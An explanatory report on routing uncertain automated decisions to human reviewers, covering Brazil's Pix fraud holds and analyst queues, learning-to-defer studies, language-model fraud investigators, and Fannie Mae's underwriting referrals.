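Guo and colleagues set their thresholds with 500 held-out cases per task and model, aiming to accept poor answers in at most 5% of cases. The measured rate was 4.2%, but it was 7.2% with only 100 held-out cases and 8.1% when the subject matter changed. These figures are more useful as measurements than as proof that the method guarantees the 5% limit. As the paper describes it, the threshold comes from the uncertainty of the good answers, so it limits how many of those the system escalates needlessly but doesn't directly limit how many bad answers get through.

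The researchers also ran an eight-week pilot in a company's customer-service division, with about 5,000 queries a day. They recalibrated weekly, and the rate of accepted poor answers was 4.8%, just within the target. Costs fell by 58%. In an audit of 500 responses, experts rated 2.6% unacceptable, compared with 1.8% before the pilot. During an unplanned 45-minute outage of the largest model, the system switched to the next largest, and quality fell by only 2.1%.

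Guo and colleagues see limited benefit in their system for uses that cannot tolerate more than 3% unacceptable answers, unless a person checks every answer. Approving payments is almost certainly one of those uses. If one in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, even a system that approved every payment would be wrong only 0.1% of the time.

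## Brazil's instant payments and the queue for human review

A person can stop a fraudulent payment only before the money leaves, which in Brazil means within an hour at most. The country's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020. Pix moves money between accounts in seconds at any time of day, and the paying bank can't reverse a completed transfer. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of Pix fraud and of the analysts who review suspicious payments, built with the central bank's open data. The paper puts Pix at 5.9 billion payments a month in 2025, averaging 414 reais (about 65 euros) each.

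The fraud checks in this case run on banks' servers. If a model on the customer's phone raised the alerts instead, they would still join the same analysts' queue.

### Why the money is hard to get back

A victim of Pix fraud can ask for a refund through a recovery scheme called MED (its Portuguese initials). The victim's bank reports the fraud to the bank that received the money, which freezes whatever is left in the account and returns it if the claim is accepted. In 2025 the scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted claims. 52% was unrecoverable because the account was empty, and 30% was the unrecovered portion of claims that were partly refunded.

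Thieves move stolen money faster than victims and banks report it. In one case from the central bank's training material, five victims paid into four "mule" accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. The mules forwarded it within two to four minutes. In under five hours, 863,000 reais had gone through four rounds of transfers and reached about 20 further accounts. A fraud notice takes one to three minutes to travel between banks, so even a victim who complains immediately may be too late. Most victims take much longer to complain. Using official complaint statistics, Zeimarani and colleagues assume a typical reporting time of 20 minutes for about a third of victims and five days for the rest.

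The central bank has tried to speed this up. Since October 2025, customers have been able to dispute a payment in their banking app, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026). Since February 2026, the receiving bank has had to freeze the money as soon as the notice arrives, before analysing the claim. The recovery rate rose to 14% in February to April. In May, banks also began tracing money that the first mule had forwarded to other accounts. The simulator projects a recovery rate of about 24% with tracing, though no official figures were available to test that. Even at that rate, most of the stolen money would be lost, so the bank's best chance is to stop the payment before it goes through.

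### Refuse, hold or let through

Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix, 26ª Reunião Plenária* (2025), a slide presentation for the payments industry, distinguishes two degrees of suspicion. If the paying bank has a well-founded suspicion of fraud, it must refuse the payment. If it has only a suspicion, it may hold the payment for longer than usual before sending it. This resembles Chow's rule, with one threshold for review and a higher one for refusal. However, the central bank acknowledged that it had no objective criterion for telling the two degrees apart. In March, Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix, 28ª Reunião Plenária* (2026) listed minimum criteria on the agenda for the second half of the year. Until they apply, each bank has to choose its own thresholds.

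Banco Central do Brasil's *Manual de Tempos do Pix* limits the hold to 30 minutes for payments ordered between 8:00 and 20:00 on business days, and to 60 minutes at night, at weekends and on holidays. The bank must tell the customer that the payment is under suspicion and let them cancel it during the review. For a scam victim, the hold works like the 30-second pause in Android's banking-app warning, but it can last much longer.

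The central bank's documents suggest that a payment should be refused if no analyst reviews it before the hold expires, whereas Zeimarani and colleagues have it settle, "as the regulation requires". Under Article 38 of Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolution BCB 1* (2020), in its English translation, the paying bank must refuse a payment if authorising it takes longer than the permitted maximum, which the manual sets at 30 or 60 minutes for suspicious payments. The translation predates the 2025 amendments, but nothing in the manual's rule on holds makes an unreviewed payment go through.

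A bank can still fail open, because holding a merely suspicious payment is optional. Shortly before the deadline, it can authorise every payment its analysts haven't reached. In effect, the bank chooses its own default action, whereas a shop terminal's default codes come from the issuer and acquirer. PixSim shows what happens when every bank lets unreviewed payments through.

### When alerts outnumber analysts

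Suppose three analysts each need six minutes per alert, so together they can review 30 an hour. If 40 alerts arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 10 an hour. The bank holds each payment for 30 minutes and releases it if no analyst has started on it by then. After an hour and a half, 15 payments are waiting, which is 30 minutes of work for the analysts. From then on, the bank releases 10 of the 40 payments flagged each hour without anyone reviewing them.

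Once the queue is full, the share of alerts that expire is

1 − (alerts reviewed per hour) / (alerts arriving per hour).

At 40 alerts an hour, 25% of alerts are approved automatically, and at 60, 50% are. A bank that lowers its alert threshold to be more careful will therefore get more automatic approvals among its alerts, not more reviews. Honest customers in the queue also wait nearly the full half hour.

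If analysts take alerts in order of arrival, an obvious fraud is as likely to expire as a borderline case. Suppose the 40 alerts an hour include four frauds. A quarter of alerts expire, so about one fraud an hour gets through unreviewed. The bank could instead raise its threshold to produce only 30 alerts an hour and approve the 10 least suspicious payments immediately. If those payments include one fraud every four hours, unreviewed frauds fall by three quarters with the same three analysts.

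PixSim includes rules that adjust in this way. In one version, the share of payments that trigger an alert is

k = k₀ / (1 + 0.25 × Q/N),

where k₀ is the usual share, Q the number of alerts waiting and N the number of analysts. With 12 alerts waiting for three analysts, Q/N is 4 and the share halves. A phone could apply such a rule only if the bank's server kept telling it how long the queue was. With a fixed threshold, it would go on escalating cases to analysts who had no time for them.

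### What PixSim takes from data and what it assumes

Each standard run simulates about 36 million payments among 1.08 million accounts over 30 days. A fraud model trains on the first 10 days, and the policies are tested on the other 20. In those 20 days, fraudsters try to steal an average of 3.25 million reais through roughly 1,900 payments by victims.

The payment amounts and the daily rhythm come from official statistics. The researchers also fitted four less visible quantities to 2025 data:

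- how often honest customers pay an account with no connection to them;
- how often the receiving bank freezes a suspicious payment on arrival;
- how many mule accounts are active;
- how often criminals abandon a mule account after a report or a freeze.

With these settings, the full-scale simulation recovered 9.6% of the contested money, close to the official 9.0% for 2025. It was less accurate for the rules of early 2026, giving 11.4% instead of 14.2%. The researchers reported this mismatch and did not change the settings to correct it, which makes the 2025 match more believable.

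The figures for the simulated analysts are largely guesses. Zeimarani and colleagues assume a median review time of six minutes. Their simulated analysts stop 85% of payments by thieves who have taken over an account, but only 55% of those in which a scammer has persuaded the customer to pay. The analysts also wrongly refuse 3% of honest payments. The 55% and 3% figures match those for the fallible reviewer in the 200-euro example, and neither has a public source. If real reviews take 12 minutes, a team of six could review only as many payments as the simulated team of three.

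### Six analysts and three

The main comparison covers four policies:

- Pass everything: no checks before settlement.
- Capped alerts: analysts review payments above a fixed score, up to an hourly maximum.
- Fixed threshold plus blocking: analysts review payments above one score, and the software refuses those above a higher score.
- Queue-aware threshold: analysts review payments above a score that rises as the queue grows, with no automatic refusals.

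The table gives shares of the victims' money, averaged over 20 runs.

| Policy | Lost, six analysts | Lost, three analysts | Stopped at the victim's bank, six analysts | Stopped at the victim's bank, three analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 78.5% | 78.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Capped alerts | 40.8% | 52.7% | 32.4% | 22.2% |
| Fixed threshold plus blocking | 12.1% | 32.0% | 56.5% | 24.4% |
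| Queue-aware threshold | 22.1% | 31.4% | 51.6% | 40.2% |

With six analysts, automatic blocking works best because it stops the most blatant frauds without using any of the analysts' time. It also harms few customers, as long as the fraud model is good. Of the 404 honest payments refused in 20 days under this policy, the software refused 43 and the analysts refused 361.

With three analysts, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expire, compared with 12% of the queue-aware rule's. The fixed rule loses its advantage, and the remaining difference of 0.6 percentage points could easily be chance (95% interval −1.9 to 3.0). An early set of ten runs suggested that the queue-aware rule was better with four analysts, but ten more runs, using a test set in advance, did not confirm this. The simulation therefore shows that a shortage of analysts removes the fixed rule's benefit, but it does not establish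 the team size at which a bank should switch rules.

The figures for lost money assume that every bank in Brazil uses the same policy. Under that assumption, money that gets past the victim's bank can still be stopped when a mule tries to forward it, because the mule's bank may hold or refuse that payment too. A bank acting alone can't count on this, so the more relevant figure for it is the share stopped at the victim's own payment. With three analysts, that share is 40% under the queue-aware rule and 24% under the alternative. This gives a bank with a small team and no influence over its competitors good reason to prefer the queue-aware rule.

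The fixed rule's results also depend on when the analysts work. When the simulated bank spread its analysts evenly over the day, 52% of the rule's alerts expired. When it scheduled the same number of working hours to match the arrival of alerts, 2% expired, and losses fell from 27% to 12%.

The small example shows why. Suppose alerts arrive at 40 an hour for ten busy hours and at 10 an hour for the other fourteen. Three analysts working around the clock could review 720 alerts a day. Only 540 arrive, but about 85 of them expire during the busy hours. Four analysts in the busy hours and two in the quiet ones would keep up with a steady flow, working 68 hours instead of 72.

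### Refusing the unreviewed payments instead

PixSim has no policy that refuses payments when their alerts expire, but its published figures allow a rough estimate for the fixed rule. Six analysts mistakenly refused 361 honest payments at an error rate of 3%, which implies that they reviewed about 12,000. Three analysts mistakenly refused only 84, so they reviewed about 2,800. With three analysts, the alerts on some 9,500 honest payments must have expired.

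In the simulator, a mistaken refusal costs 50 reais plus 2% of the payment, which averages about 80 reais across the analysts' mistakes. Refusing 9,500 more honest payments would therefore cost about 755,000 reais, equal to 23% of the victims' money at stake.

The benefit would be between 20% and 32% of that money. It can't exceed the 32% lost with three analysts. It should be at least 20%, the difference between that loss and the loss with six analysts, because six analysts review nearly every alert but still miss some frauds, while a refusal stops them all.

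So the two defaults come out about even, and the choice depends on what a false block costs. Refusing is clearly better if the cost is half the amount assumed in PixSim, and approving is clearly better if it is twice that amount. The estimate also leaves out how criminals could exploit automatic approval, for example by sending their payments at the busiest hour or first setting off a burst of alerts with harmless payments.

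### How a weak model refused 422,800 honest payments

The results so far depend on a fraud model that is probably too good. It ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest payment about 95% of the time (an AUC of 0.95). To test a worse model, Zeimarani and colleagues added random noise to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of fraud.

Large noise pushes many scores to the top of the scale. Log-odds of 10 correspond to a probability of 99.995%. At log-odds of 40, the probability is so close to 100% that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The score is then saturated, and the software can no longer rank payments at the maximum by how suspicious they are.

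This makes a rule that blocks only the highest scores refuse far too many payments. Suppose a bank wants to refuse the 10 most suspicious of every 100,000 payments, but 1,800 of the 100,000 score exactly 1. The cutoff for the top 10 is then 1, so the rule refuses all 1,800.

With the weakest model in the simulation, which had an AUC of 0.70, the fixed rule refused 422,800 honest payments in 20 days, or nearly one in 50 of all payments. The harm came to about 24 million reais, more than seven times the amount the fraudsters tried to steal, so doing nothing would have been much better.

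A bank that tracked only fraud losses would have missed the problem, because victims lost 55% of their money with this model and 57% with a better one (AUC 0.82) that made fewer than 2,000 false blocks. Counting refusals per hour would have revealed the problem immediately. A cap on automatic refusals would have limited the damage, although it wouldn't have made the model better at finding fraud.

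The queue-aware rule failed in the opposite direction, by sending too many alerts, and it did so with a less noisy model. Its threshold was capped at 0.999. When the AUC fell to 0.87, so many payments scored above the cap that the rule kept sending alerts however long the queue was. About 99% of the alerts expired, and victims lost 75% of their money, almost as much as with no checks. The version that alerts on a share of payments, using the formula above, still worked at that AUC but broke down with the weakest model.

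A model that weak is plausible. During development, a default setting in the researchers' software stopped training too early in six of ten runs because only about one payment in 18,000 was fraudulent. The resulting models had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.78. The researchers noticed the problem and turned the setting off, but the software had given no error message.

Even a high AUC can mislead. The model normally uses data on the recipient's account from the central bank's directory, such as how many payments the account has received. Without those counts, the AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.99, yet the share of the victims' money that the fixed rule flagged or blocked fell from 88% to 43%. The AUC averages over millions of ordinary payments, while analysts review only the few with the highest scores. A bank should therefore measure how much fraud the model finds within the number of alerts its team can review.

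### What the simulation leaves open

No public figure shows how much fraud Brazilian banks stop before settlement, so the 12.1% can't be checked against real results. The researchers call their loss levels optimistic. With the AUC of 0.82, the fixed rule cuts losses from 78% to 57%, which may be closer to what a real bank could expect. The comparisons between policies are more useful than the loss levels, though they also depend on the assumptions about the analysts.

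Another weakness of the simulation is that its mule accounts do little except receive and forward stolen money, which makes them easier to spot than real ones. When the researchers gave the simulated accounts ordinary activity and balances, the recovery scheme got back 79% of the money, far above the official 9%. Real mules may be busy accounts that are nearly always empty, but the researchers have not yet built a version that fits all the evidence.

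The simulator also includes only fraud that victims report and banks accept. When the researchers increased this fraud fivefold but kept six analysts, every policy except passing everything lost between 37% and 59% of the victims' money. The simulated analysts don't tire or hurry as the queue grows, and the simulated customers never cancel a payment during the hold, although the rules allow it. A trial at a real bank could measure both behaviors.

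### Longer holds

Brazil is about to introduce a much longer hold for some cryptocurrency transfers. Under Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB nº 584* (2026), from 1 January 2027 firms must wait 24 hours after receiving a customer's funds before sending crypto-assets to a foreign crypto company or to a wallet that the customer controls directly. The hold has a consequence trigger, an amount above 10,000 US dollars per transfer or per day, and also applies to smaller transfers that the firm selects using its own risk criteria.

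After the 24 hours, a firm that has completed its risk analysis must release the transfer or reject it. The resolution does not provide for automatic approval of a transfer that nobody has reviewed. A firm may release a transfer before the 24 hours end, but it must document its reasons and keep them available to the central bank.

A 24-hour hold is long enough to absorb a busy spell. In the example with three analysts, four hours at 40 alerts an hour would leave 40 payments waiting. If arrivals then dropped to 20 an hour, the analysts would clear the backlog in another four hours, before any hold expired. With the 30-minute hold, 25 payments would have gone through unreviewed. A longer hold doesn't help a team that gets more alerts than it can handle every day. It also doesn't suit purchases in a shop, where few customers would wait 24 hours for a payment to clear.

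Pix has its own, longer hold at the receiving bank. If that bank suspects fraud, it must credit the money but freeze it for up to 72 hours while it investigates, and then release it or send it back. Since 2025 this has covered business accounts as well as personal ones. The transfer still arrives in seconds, and only the recipient has to wait. In the simulation without checks by the paying bank, these freezes returned 15% of the victims' money, more than twice as much as the recovery scheme.

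## Sending fraud alerts to analysts or to a language-model investigator

In the Brazilian simulation, analysts received the payments that the fraud model scored as most suspicious. A bank short of analysts could instead send them the payments that they would judge more accurately than the model. Researchers call this learning to defer. Some have also tried replacing the analyst with a language model that has tools for gathering evidence and is instructed to give a verdict.

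These systems run on servers. A phone could do the first scoring, but only the server has data on which analysts are free and how well each has judged similar cases.

### When the analyst is weak on the hard case

Under the simplest version of Chow's rule, the system hands off the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. Learning to defer adds an estimate of how likely a particular reviewer is to be right about the same case. The system then hands off the case only if the reviewer is more likely to be right than the model.

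The two rules differ when the same cases are hard for both. Suppose an analyst is as accurate as Zeimarani and colleagues assumed, stopping 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams, and approving 97% of honest payments. (Takeovers are easier to spot because they leave traces on the device.) The analyst has time for one of two alerts:

- A suspected scam, with a 70% probability of fraud. The model would refuse it and be right 70% of the time. The analyst would be right 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 97% = 68% of the time.
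- A suspected takeover, with an 80% probability of fraud. The model would be right 80% of the time, and the analyst 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 97% = 87% of the time.

A rule based on the model's confidence sends the scam alert to the analyst. Over 100 such pairs of alerts, that rule gets about 148 of 200 decisions right, two fewer than using no analyst. Learning to defer sends the analyst the takeover alert instead and gets 157 right.

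The benefit of escalation shrinks quickly as reviewers become less accurate. *Majority Voting Versus Learned-Threshold Score Aggregation for Verifying IoT Security Events* reports this effect in security alerts from connected devices. Without review, the system avoided 67.6% of the misses that a simpler rule made. Sending 23.5% of events to a perfect reviewer raised that share to 82.1%, but a reviewer who was right 70% of the time raised it only to 70.0%.

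To estimate a reviewer's accuracy, a bank needs that person's past decisions and the true outcome of each case. Outcomes are hard to get for refused applications, because the bank may never learn whether the applicant was honest.

### Fifty simulated analysts

Feedzai, a Portuguese company that makes fraud-detection software, simulated analysts to make up for the shortage of data. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of one million artificial applications to open a bank account, modelled on real ones, with decisions by 50 simulated analysts. The researchers created each decision by taking the right answer and flipping it with a probability that depended on the application's details and the fraud model's score. Some analysts rely heavily on the score, some consider only a few details, and some are especially likely to refuse honest applicants aged 50 or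 over.

The dataset also limits how many cases each analyst can take from a batch, and in some tests half of the analysts are absent. The researchers compared three methods in 300 scenarios:

- Confidence only: the software refuses the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, gives the next highest to analysts at random until they have no capacity left, and accepts the rest.
- Case by case: a second model predicts each analyst's errors, and each application goes to the available analyst with the lowest expected cost.
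- Whole batch: the software uses the same predictions to find the cheapest assignment for the batch as a whole.

The penalty was 1 point for a missed fraud and about one nineteenth of a point for a false refusal. With all four types of analyst on the team, the fraud model alone had a penalty of 918 points. Confidence-only escalation reduced this to 746 to 768, depending on the workload limits, and the two analyst-aware methods reduced it to 765 to 790. Confidence-only escalation had the lowest average penalty in all 16 combinations of limits.

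Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts miss them. When all the analysts had simple habits, such as following the model's score, the whole-batch method performed best, by up to about 5%.

Taking the analysts' habits into account also made refusals somewhat fairer. When analysts could take up to half of each batch and none were absent, the lower of the two age groups' false-refusal rates was 36% of the higher one under the whole-batch method and 29% under confidence-only escalation.

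### Assigning a whole batch at once

Feedzai's later system, DeCCaF, develops the whole-batch idea. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe how it works:

1. An alert model flags suspicious applications.
2. A classifier trained on past alerts estimates the probability that each new alert is a fraud.
3. A third model takes the application's details and an analyst's identity, and estimates the probability that this analyst would be right. It covers the whole team, so it can learn habits that the analysts share, and it needs only one analyst's decision on each past case.
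4. A solver assigns every alert in the batch to the classifier or an analyst. It maximises the total probability of right decisions within each person's workload. Both probability models give costlier errors more weight in training.

The solver can accept a slightly worse choice on one alert to make a much better one on another. For example, two analysts, Ana and Ben, might each have time for one of two alerts. Ana would be right 95% of the time on the first alert and 90% on the second, while Ben would be right 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. A simple system that gives each alert in turn to the best available analyst would assign the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for an average accuracy of 77.5%. Swapping the assignments raises the average to 90%.

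Alves and colleagues compared DeCCaF with four alternatives, using teams of nine simulated analysts. The table shows the average penalty per 100 alerts when a missed fraud counts as 1 point and a false refusal as 0.057. The columns differ in how many honest applications the alert model flags.

| Method | 5% of honest applications flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every alert | 4.79 | 5.27 |
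| Classifier decides every alert | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Separate model for each analyst | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

The researchers report that DeCCaF reduced costs by an average of 8.4% across six scenarios with different costs and alert rates. That figure is probably relative to the separate models, another form of learning to defer, because the published averages imply a reduction of about 13% against random assignment and 25% against the classifier alone. DeCCaF did no better than random assignment in the scenario where alerts were few and false refusals cost very little.

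These results don't overturn the earlier finding in favour of confidence-only escalation, because the tests didn't include that method. The tests also fixed the classifier's share at about a tenth of the alerts, so they show how to divide work among analysts but not how much work to automate.

The simulated analysts are the larger weakness. Their errors follow a formula based on the application's details, which a model can learn. Real analysts may err for reasons the data doesn't record, such as a confusing phone call with the customer, so the 8.4% could shrink or disappear with them.

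Assigning alerts in batches also takes time, because the bank has to collect them first and the solver's answers kept improving for up to a minute. That delay is fine for a new account or a payment on a 30-minute hold, but not for a customer at a till.

Alves and colleagues also warn that if the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's measured accuracy falls. They suggest giving every analyst some random cases, which would allow a fair comparison and supply new training data.

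### Real analysts and tired ones

Experiments with real fraud analysts are small and don't test learning to defer, but they show how much the simulations may leave out. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) found that analysts decided about 25% faster when they could see the fraud model's score, but were less accurate. With the score, they caught 25% of frauds and flagged about 20% of honest payments. In the 200-euro example, a reviewer had to catch at least about 35% of frauds to be worth using.

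*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), a follow-up with three analysts, found large differences in how long they took, but no significant difference in their results on a measure that gives missed frauds more weight than false alarms. If that is typical, a bank would gain more from knowing how fast each analyst works than from predicting who will be right.

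An analyst's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues trained a system to follow such changes, using how far the reviewer was into the work session and which of their recent answers were right.

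Researchers replayed the real answers of three people who had each labelled 200 images. Compared with ordinary learning to defer, the system's overall accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher for the three people, although the smallest gain could be chance. In simulations, withholding all feedback on the reviewers' recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. That is encouraging for fraud teams, who may wait weeks to learn whether a decision was right. Most of the benefit came from knowing when a person usually tires.

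Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, add that each case a reviewer takes makes the later ones harder. Their system therefore learns to save the reviewer's attention for cases that need it. They tested it on images and simulated the reviewer's fatigue. Neither fatigue study includes fraud cases. A system that tracks individual errors could also easily become a tool for monitoring staff, a risk that Mou and colleagues acknowledge.

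### A language model in the analyst's place

A language model doesn't tire, and it can write down its reasons. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested whether it also makes better decisions than the fraud classifier that passes cases to it. The test used payments from PaySim, a simulated mobile-money dataset in which about one payment in 775 is fraudulent.

The investigator was Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. It could call four tools, which returned:

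- the payment's details;
- the classifier's score and the five inputs that had influenced it most;
- the connections of the sending and receiving accounts;
- the distance to the most similar known frauds and known honest payments.

The investigator then had to choose "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and explain why. Sharma gave it 60 payments that the classifier had scored between 20% and 80%, half of them fraudulent. It got 39 right (65.0%). Treating every payment with a score of at least 50% as fraud got 43 right (71.7%).

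The investigator overruled the classifier eight times and was wrong six times, each time with a coherent rationale. One of these errors involved a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,567 units of the simulated currency, sent to an account that had received money from nine senders. The classifier put the chance of fraud at 68%. The investigator cited this score as the strongest evidence, but classified the payment as honest because the nearest honest example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one.

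In all eight overrulings, the investigator changed "fraud" to "not fraud" because of the distances. It never chose to escalate. Sharma points out that all its tools drew on the same data and classifier, so it had no independent evidence. A larger cloud model that receives only the phone's own inputs has the same limitation.

Sixty cases are too few to show that the investigator is worse. Even if its decisions to overrule were as likely to help as to harm, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to two 29% of the time.

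The even mix of frauds and honest payments also makes the result hard to apply to a bank. The investigator wrongly cleared 6 of the 30 frauds and rightly cleared 2 of the 30 honest payments. But among all the payments that Sharma's basic classifier scored between 20% and 80%, only 0.18% were frauds. (The scores are so inflated because Sharma gave frauds extra weight in training to make up for their rarity.)

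In 10,000 such payments, the same rates would release about 4 of the 18 frauds and spare about 665 honest customers a refusal. At the costs in the 200-euro example, the released frauds would cost the bank roughly 700 euros, and the avoided refusals would save it 6,650. A rate based on two honest payments is far too uncertain to justify using the investigator, but the example shows that an investigator with lower accuracy on a balanced sample can still cost the bank less in practice.

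### Disagreement as a trigger

The investigator never referred a payment to a person, so Sharma tried adding a rule. It sends a payment to a person if the investigator's verdict differs from the classifier's and the classifier's score is at most 35% or at least 65%. Otherwise, the investigator's verdict stands.

This rule would have escalated two of the 60 payments, and the investigator was wrong about both. But Sharma devised the rule after looking at these cases, so its success on them is no evidence that it would work on new ones. Half of the rule never applied, because the classifier's score was above 50% in every disagreement.

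Even on the 58 payments that the rule left to the software, the classifier would have made a better final decider, with 41 right to the investigator's 39. The classifier was also wrong no more often when the two disagreed (2 of 8 cases, or 25%) than when they agreed (15 of 52, or 29%).

Disagreement should be more informative when each side has evidence that the other lacks. For example, a model on the phone might classify a payment as normal for this customer when the server has just received three complaints about the payee. A person could then weigh both facts.

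### Investigators with better evidence

Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave a language-model investigator a wider range of evidence. Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for business advertising accounts that criminals had taken over. The model's tools covered evidence such as payment patterns, the account's history and the age of the website in the advertisement. They tested it on 397 difficult real accounts whose true status specialists had decided.

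| Who decided | Share of hijacked accounts found | Share of flagged accounts that were hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model investigator | 92% | 25% |
| Trained human reviewers | 52% | 51% |
| Learned rules using the investigator's evidence | 66% | 45% |

The investigator flagged far too many accounts, despite instructions to assume that an account was not hijacked. Sharma's investigator flagged too few cases. A bank therefore can't assume that an investigator will be either cautious or lenient, and has to measure both false alarms and missed fraud.

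In the last row, the language model still collected the evidence, but a set of learned rules and a simple probability model made the decision. This removed 97 of the investigator's 138 false alarms but missed 13 more hijacked accounts. On a measure that combines both kinds of error, this approach did better than the investigator, by a statistically significant margin, and about as well as the human reviewers.

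In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) found a similar benefit from evidence with simulated money-laundering alerts. A language model working from the alert alone found 60% of the suspicious ones, and 31% of the alerts it escalated were suspicious. For a conventional classifier that used the links between accounts, the figures were 71% and 46%.

The researchers then gave the language model the relevant policies, customer records and similar past cases. They also checked whether its decision changed when they altered a key fact. The model now found 75% of the suspicious alerts, and 53% of its escalations were right. The share of its citations that pointed to evidence it had received rose from 62% to 98%.

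Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may not fail in the same ways. *AMLBench* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra on 24 real cases of tracing stolen cryptocurrency, the largest with about 2.6 million transfers. But tracing money is a different task from judging when a classifier is wrong, and no published study appears to have tested a leading model on payments that a fraud classifier was unsure about. A stronger model might not have put so much weight on the distances to past cases, but it still couldn't have used evidence that its tools didn't provide.

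Time and cost are also obstacles. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), a language model reviewed 31% of 12,439 cases of possible malicious software. The average decision time rose from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds, and the slowest 5% of decisions took more than 22 seconds. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, improved by only 0.004.

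Comparable figures for fraud are missing. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 publications on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None reported calibration, the cost of a decision or a clear measure of how long a decision took.

Language models may be more useful for writing up cases than for deciding them. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month of live use by three analysts looking for money mules. A separate detection system chose the alerts, and a language model explained them. The share of alerts that proved worth investigating rose from 61% to 89%, while their number rose from 211 to 302 a month. The detection system probably caused both increases, but the analysts said the explanations made the alerts easier to assess.

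In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six professional investigators rated a language model's drafts of suspicious-activity reports, which firms file with the authorities. They scored the drafts 70% for completeness and 61% for time saved, based on their own judgment rather than on timed work.

A written explanation can also mislead analysts. Fraud analysts became less accurate when they saw a score without an explanation, and a fluent but mistaken argument might sway them more. Sharma did not test this, but a bank could do so by giving some analysts the investigator's evidence without its verdict.

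### Anomaly scores for single payments

Sharma's study also tested an anomaly score, which measures how unusual a payment is. The score came from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs into fewer numbers and is trained to rebuild the inputs from them. This one compressed ten facts about a payment into four numbers. Because it was trained only on legitimate payments, it should rebuild ordinary payments well and unusual ones badly.

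The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt inputs, with all of them on a common scale. If the network rebuilds nine of the ten inputs exactly and misses the other by 2, the error is 2²/10 = 0.4. Sharma gave this number to the classifier as an extra input.

Sharma judged the result by average precision, which is higher when the frauds are closer to the top of a list of payments sorted by score. To calculate it, you take the share of payments so far that were frauds at each fraud on the list, then average those shares.

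| Payments | Without anomaly score | With anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| All test payments | 0.768 | 0.766 |
| Payments that the basic classifier scored 20–80% | 0.006 | 0.014 |

The anomaly score did not help over all payments, but it more than doubled average precision among the uncertain ones. Even there, average precision was only 0.014. An analyst working down the ranked list would find, on average, about 14 frauds in every 1,000 payments checked, and would still spend nearly all their time on honest customers. The uncertain group contained only 184 frauds and Sharma ran the comparison once, so the size of the gain is a rough estimate.

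Sharma did not use the error alone to trigger a handoff. A bank that did so would pass on every payment that was unusual enough, including an honest customer's first deposit on a house, and would miss a fraud that looked like an everyday purchase.

An autoencoder of this size has 254 parameters and would take up about a kilobyte, so it would easily fit on a phone or a payment terminal. Sharma's version could not run there unchanged, because three of its ten inputs concern the recipient's balance, which the phone doesn't have. Two of those three depend on the balance after the payment, which even a bank's server doesn't have when it decides whether to let the payment through. An on-device version would have to use other facts, such as the hour, the amount and whether the customer has paid this person before.

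Information about other accounts helped detect a different kind of fraud. Sharma added 40 artificial fraud rings to the data, each with five accounts passing money among themselves. The basic classifier caught 30 of the 39 ring payments in the test set. With extra inputs, such as the number of different senders who had paid the recipient, it caught all 39. The test was fairly easy because the classifier had already seen other payments from the same rings in training. Even so, the number of senders is a good example of evidence that a server has and a phone lacks.

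## Loan underwriting software that refers cases to people

A lender can take days over a loan application, while a bank has at most an hour to stop a suspicious Pix payment. The extra time lets an underwriter, who judges whether an applicant is likely to repay, ask for another payslip or an explanation of an old debt. American mortgage lenders have used software that refers cases to underwriters for decades, and the referral rules are public.

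Fannie Mae, a company under US government control, buys mortgages from lenders. Its program Desktop Underwriter (DU) estimates the probability that a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments, then recommends whether the lender should approve the loan. Lenders submit each application to DU, which runs on servers.

### The four results

- Approve/Eligible: the risk is acceptable and the loan meets Fannie Mae's requirements.
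- Approve/Ineligible: the loan breaks a rule. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-06, Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023) also lists certain combinations of features as a possible reason.
- Refer with Caution: the risk is too high for Fannie Mae to buy the loan on DU's recommendation.
- Out of Scope: DU can't assess this kind of loan, property or borrower. An underwriter must do it instead, according to *Out of Scope Recommendations*, a copy of the official rule.

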